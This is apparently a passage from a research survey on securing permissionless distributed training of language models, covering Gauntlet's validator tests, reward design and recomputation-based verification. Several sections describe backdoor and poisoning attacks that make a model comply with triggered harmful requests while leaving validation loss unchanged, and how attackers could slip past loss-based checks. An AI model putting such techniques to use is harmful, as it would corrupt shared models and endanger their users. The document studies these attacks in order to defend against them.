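*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gauntlet with an earlier run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds. Gauntlet's main test is a loss score, the descent score from Zeno++ without the penalty for long steps. The validator calculates it by comparing the model's loss on a random batch of data before and after applying a worker's message. The scores vary widely from round to round, but the ranking of workers within a round is more consistent, so the validator turns the rankings into a long-term rating using a system designed for multiplayer games.

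Calculating the score takes a lot of computation, so the validator in the 1.2-billion-parameter run tested only five workers per round, while messages from the 15 best-rated workers updated the model. At least two thirds of the messages used in each round had therefore not been through that round's loss test.

A second test is meant to catch workers that copy another worker's message or register twice and upload the same message. Each worker must train on data assigned to it, and it passes if its message lowers the loss more on those data than on random data. The validator keeps a running average of the results, counting +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and multiplies the worker's rating by this average to get its score. A worker that ignores its assigned data should pass about half the time, so its average and score should be close to zero.

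The validator also puts many more workers through checks that take little compute. A message must arrive on time and in the right format, and the worker must send a small sample of its model parameters to show that it is in step with the validator. In the earlier run, the validator tolerated a difference of about three updates. Each failure multiplies the running average by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to 24% of its starting value.

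The remaining safeguard is financial. Workers' rewards grow with the square of the gap between their score and the lowest score. If scores rose in proportion to computing power, one worker with ten GPUs would earn ten times as much as ten workers with one GPU each, which discourages people from splitting their hardware among many identities. Validators must stake tokens, which they risk losing if they behave dishonestly.

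| Safeguard | Proof that it protects training | Test under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loss score and rating | None | None; simulations covered a worker with extra data and one that had fallen behind |
| Comparison of assigned and random data | None | None |
| Timing, format and synchronisation checks | None | None |
| Equalising the lengths of messages | None for convergence | Benefit reported, without figures |
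| Rewards and stakes | None | None |

Simulations suggest that the loss rating can detect poor work. A worker three updates behind soon received a lower rating, and a worker that processed twice as much data received a higher one. Neither worker was trying to deceive the validator. Lidin and colleagues' evaluation of Covenant-72B covers benchmarks, communication and participation, but not attacks. About 30% of submissions did not enter the model, but that figure does not separate attackers from workers with technical problems.

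The financial safeguards also depend on how Bittensor distributes its rewards. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed nearly two years of data from the whole network, not specifically from Gauntlet, and found that stake strongly predicted earnings, while performance was only weakly rewarded. Even a well-designed reward deters only workers who want the money, and a saboteur may be willing to lose it.

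### What the theorems would require

The theorems for robust aggregation assume a reliable server. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the largest stake supplied both the official copies of the model and the list of selected workers. If that validator were dishonest, it could leave every honest worker off the list.

The company behind Covenant-72B later left Bittensor and accused Jacob Steeves, a co-author of the Gauntlet paper, of keeping control over the network, according to The Block's article *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*. A fall in the price of TAO, Bittensor's token, also reduces what a dishonest validator has to lose.

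The workers average the messages that the validator has chosen, but this average does not satisfy the (f, κ) inequality. Suppose 16 honest workers send the same vector v and one attacker sends −v. A robust rule must return v, but the average is 15/17 of v. Equalising the messages' lengths prevents one huge message from taking over, as it could with a plain average, but every accepted attacker still has some influence.

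Several attackers working together have much more influence than one. If 16 honest messages of length 1 pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would have a length of only about 4, and four attackers sending the same vector could cancel it. Real messages agree to some extent, so cancelling them would take more attackers. Such an attack would also raise the loss and lower the attackers' ratings, but it might do some damage first. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge in the Gauntlet paper that a single bad message can get through before the score falls, and that some malicious behaviour may never be detected.

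Other conditions are easier to meet. The workers train on different parts of the same collection of web text, so ζ² should be small. The loss score, like Zeno++, does not need an honest majority, although attackers can control the average if they fill most of the places. But even the theorem for Zeno++ gives an uninformative bound and covers single gradients that the server tests before each update. None of the robustness theorems in the earlier sections covers AdamW, local steps and Top-k with error feedback together.

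### Attacks that leave the loss almost unchanged

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in a billion-parameter language model that was meant to make it comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. They divided the model's layers among four participants and let one attacker control a middle group of layers while the model was fine-tuned on financial conversations.

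Adding the trigger reduced the share of safe responses from 80% to 6%. The validation loss hardly changed. The researchers then trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but the backdoor still worked on 60% of them.

The attacker in this experiment directly controlled some of the layers, whereas a worker in Covenant-72B can only contribute to an average over all of them. We therefore can't infer from the 60% figure how well a similar attack would work against Gauntlet. But the experiment does show that serious damage may not appear in the validation loss, and Gauntlet relies mainly on the loss to detect harmful messages.

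Averaging does not necessarily stop a backdoor from spreading either. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied 16 participants that exchange and average small add-on modules called adapters. With a single attacker, honest participants absorbed part of the backdoor and passed it on to their neighbours. The study proposes a defence called CHORUS, in which participants test the adapters they receive by prompting the model and judging its behaviour. Several participants pool their judgements so that none has to decide alone.

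In reinforcement learning, workers can exchange text instead of gradients. Each generates answers to problems, and all train on the answers that earn a high reward. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes attacks in which one of four workers contributed answers that were correct but contained unwanted material. The reward depended on the format and the final result, so training reinforced the unwanted material too. In the most successful attack, the honest workers' models reproduced it in nearly all their answers after about 40 rounds. An attack on programming tasks succeeded more than half the time.

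Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. One checks whether the shared model would plausibly have generated the answer, which works best if all workers have the same model. The other uses a language model to judge the answer. Together they stopped every type of attack except one, which taught models to write needlessly long answers. That attack got through because honest answers can also be long. A limit on length would reduce the problem.

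### Recomputing work and expelling cheats

Other workers can check a message by repeating the computation that should have produced it, instead of judging it by its effects. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) combines such checks with centered clipping. All workers must have access to the same data, and a public random seed determines each worker's batch, so anyone can reproduce its gradient.

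Before the workers exchange gradients, each publishes a hash of its gradient, a short fingerprint that commits it to those exact numbers. The workers then divide up the coordinates, and each aggregates one part using centered clipping. After the update, a joint random draw picks m validators and gives each of them one worker to check. Because the draw happens after the workers have committed to their gradients, an attacker cannot tell in advance which steps will go unchecked.

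If a validator finds a discrepancy, it accuses the worker, and all the others repeat the computation. They expel the worker if the accusation is true and the validator if it is false. The workers use another random test to check that nobody has falsified the aggregation.

Gorbunov and colleagues proved that if fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, the number of steps needed to bring the expected squared gradient norm down to ε is of order

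LΔ/ε + LΔσ²/(nε²) + nfσ²/(mε)

The theorem has no error floor, because attackers can cheat only a limited number of times on average before being expelled. The last term comes from the attacks, and as ε shrinks it grows more slowly than the middle term, which comes from ordinary noise. With 16 workers, seven of them Byzantine, and one validator, the attack term is smaller than the noise term once ε is below about LΔ/1,800, ignoring constants.

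The experiments used the same numbers of workers and attackers. On CIFAR-10, seven attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. Honest validators usually expelled all of them within 150 steps, and the model recovered its accuracy. One validator was enough for every attack except A Little Is Enough, which required two. The method also recovered from attacks on ALBERT-large, a language model, but those tests did not include A Little Is Enough or Fall of Empires.

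Validators check gradients instead of computing new ones, so two validators among 16 workers use an eighth of the computing power. With n workers, each also sends on the order of n² extra numbers per step, which is negligible for a large model. Newcomers must compute gradients honestly for a while before their work counts. This is meant to stop one person from joining under many names, but Gorbunov and colleagues describe it as a heuristic and do not prove it works.

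Applying the method to Covenant-72B would be harder. Repeating one worker's round would occupy an eight-GPU machine for another 20 minutes, so checking two of 20 workers would add about 10% to the computation. But the validator would also need the worker's stored error and the two running averages that AdamW keeps for each parameter. At four bytes per number, together these take up 864 gigabytes, more than 400 times the size of the message.

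The validator also can't rely on exact comparison, because different machines can round the same calculation differently. It would have to tolerate small discrepancies, and an attacker could hide changes within that tolerance. Gauntlet also encourages workers to process extra data or tune their settings. Lidin and colleagues point out that existing schemes for verifying training do not allow for such improvements, so a strict validator would reject some of the most useful contributions.

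Newer methods apply spot checks to longer stretches of training. In *SciCheck* (2026), the person training a model records its state at the start and end of each segment and publishes a hash of these records. A verifier then recomputes randomly chosen segments. *OVIG* (2026) assigns the recomputation to a committee, and *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses measurements recorded during training to decide which intervals to repeat. *OVIG* and *ReplayAudit* are designed for customers who pay someone else to train a model. None of the three methods has to handle dozens of workers whose updates mix in every round.

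Spot checks are good at catching persistent cheating. If an attacker falsifies 1% of all segments, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 300 checks have a 95% chance. If the attacker falsifies only 0.2%, the chance with 100 checks falls to 18%.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) argues that random checks fail against attacks that do their damage within a few steps, and that repeating all the work halves the speed of training. It studies training in which each worker holds only some of the model's layers. Trusted verifiers between the layers compare the signals that workers send with running averages of earlier signals. The method needs a starting period with only honest workers and assumes that fewer than half of the workers at each stage are malicious.

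SENTINEL generally detected malicious workers with an F1 score above 90% in more than 75 attack setups. It trained models with up to four billion parameters on as many as 176 workers. It missed weaker attacks more often than those that raised the loss most. The attacks were designed to disrupt training, so these results provide little evidence about whether it can detect backdoors that keep the loss low.

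Gorbunov and colleagues' method can wait for a random check to catch an attacker because centered clipping limits the damage the attacker can do in the meantime. Expelling the attacker does not undo that damage. On CIFAR-10, further honest training repaired it, but the backdoor in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment survived even training meant to make the model safer. After detecting such an attack, the operators might have to restore a copy of the model saved before it began.
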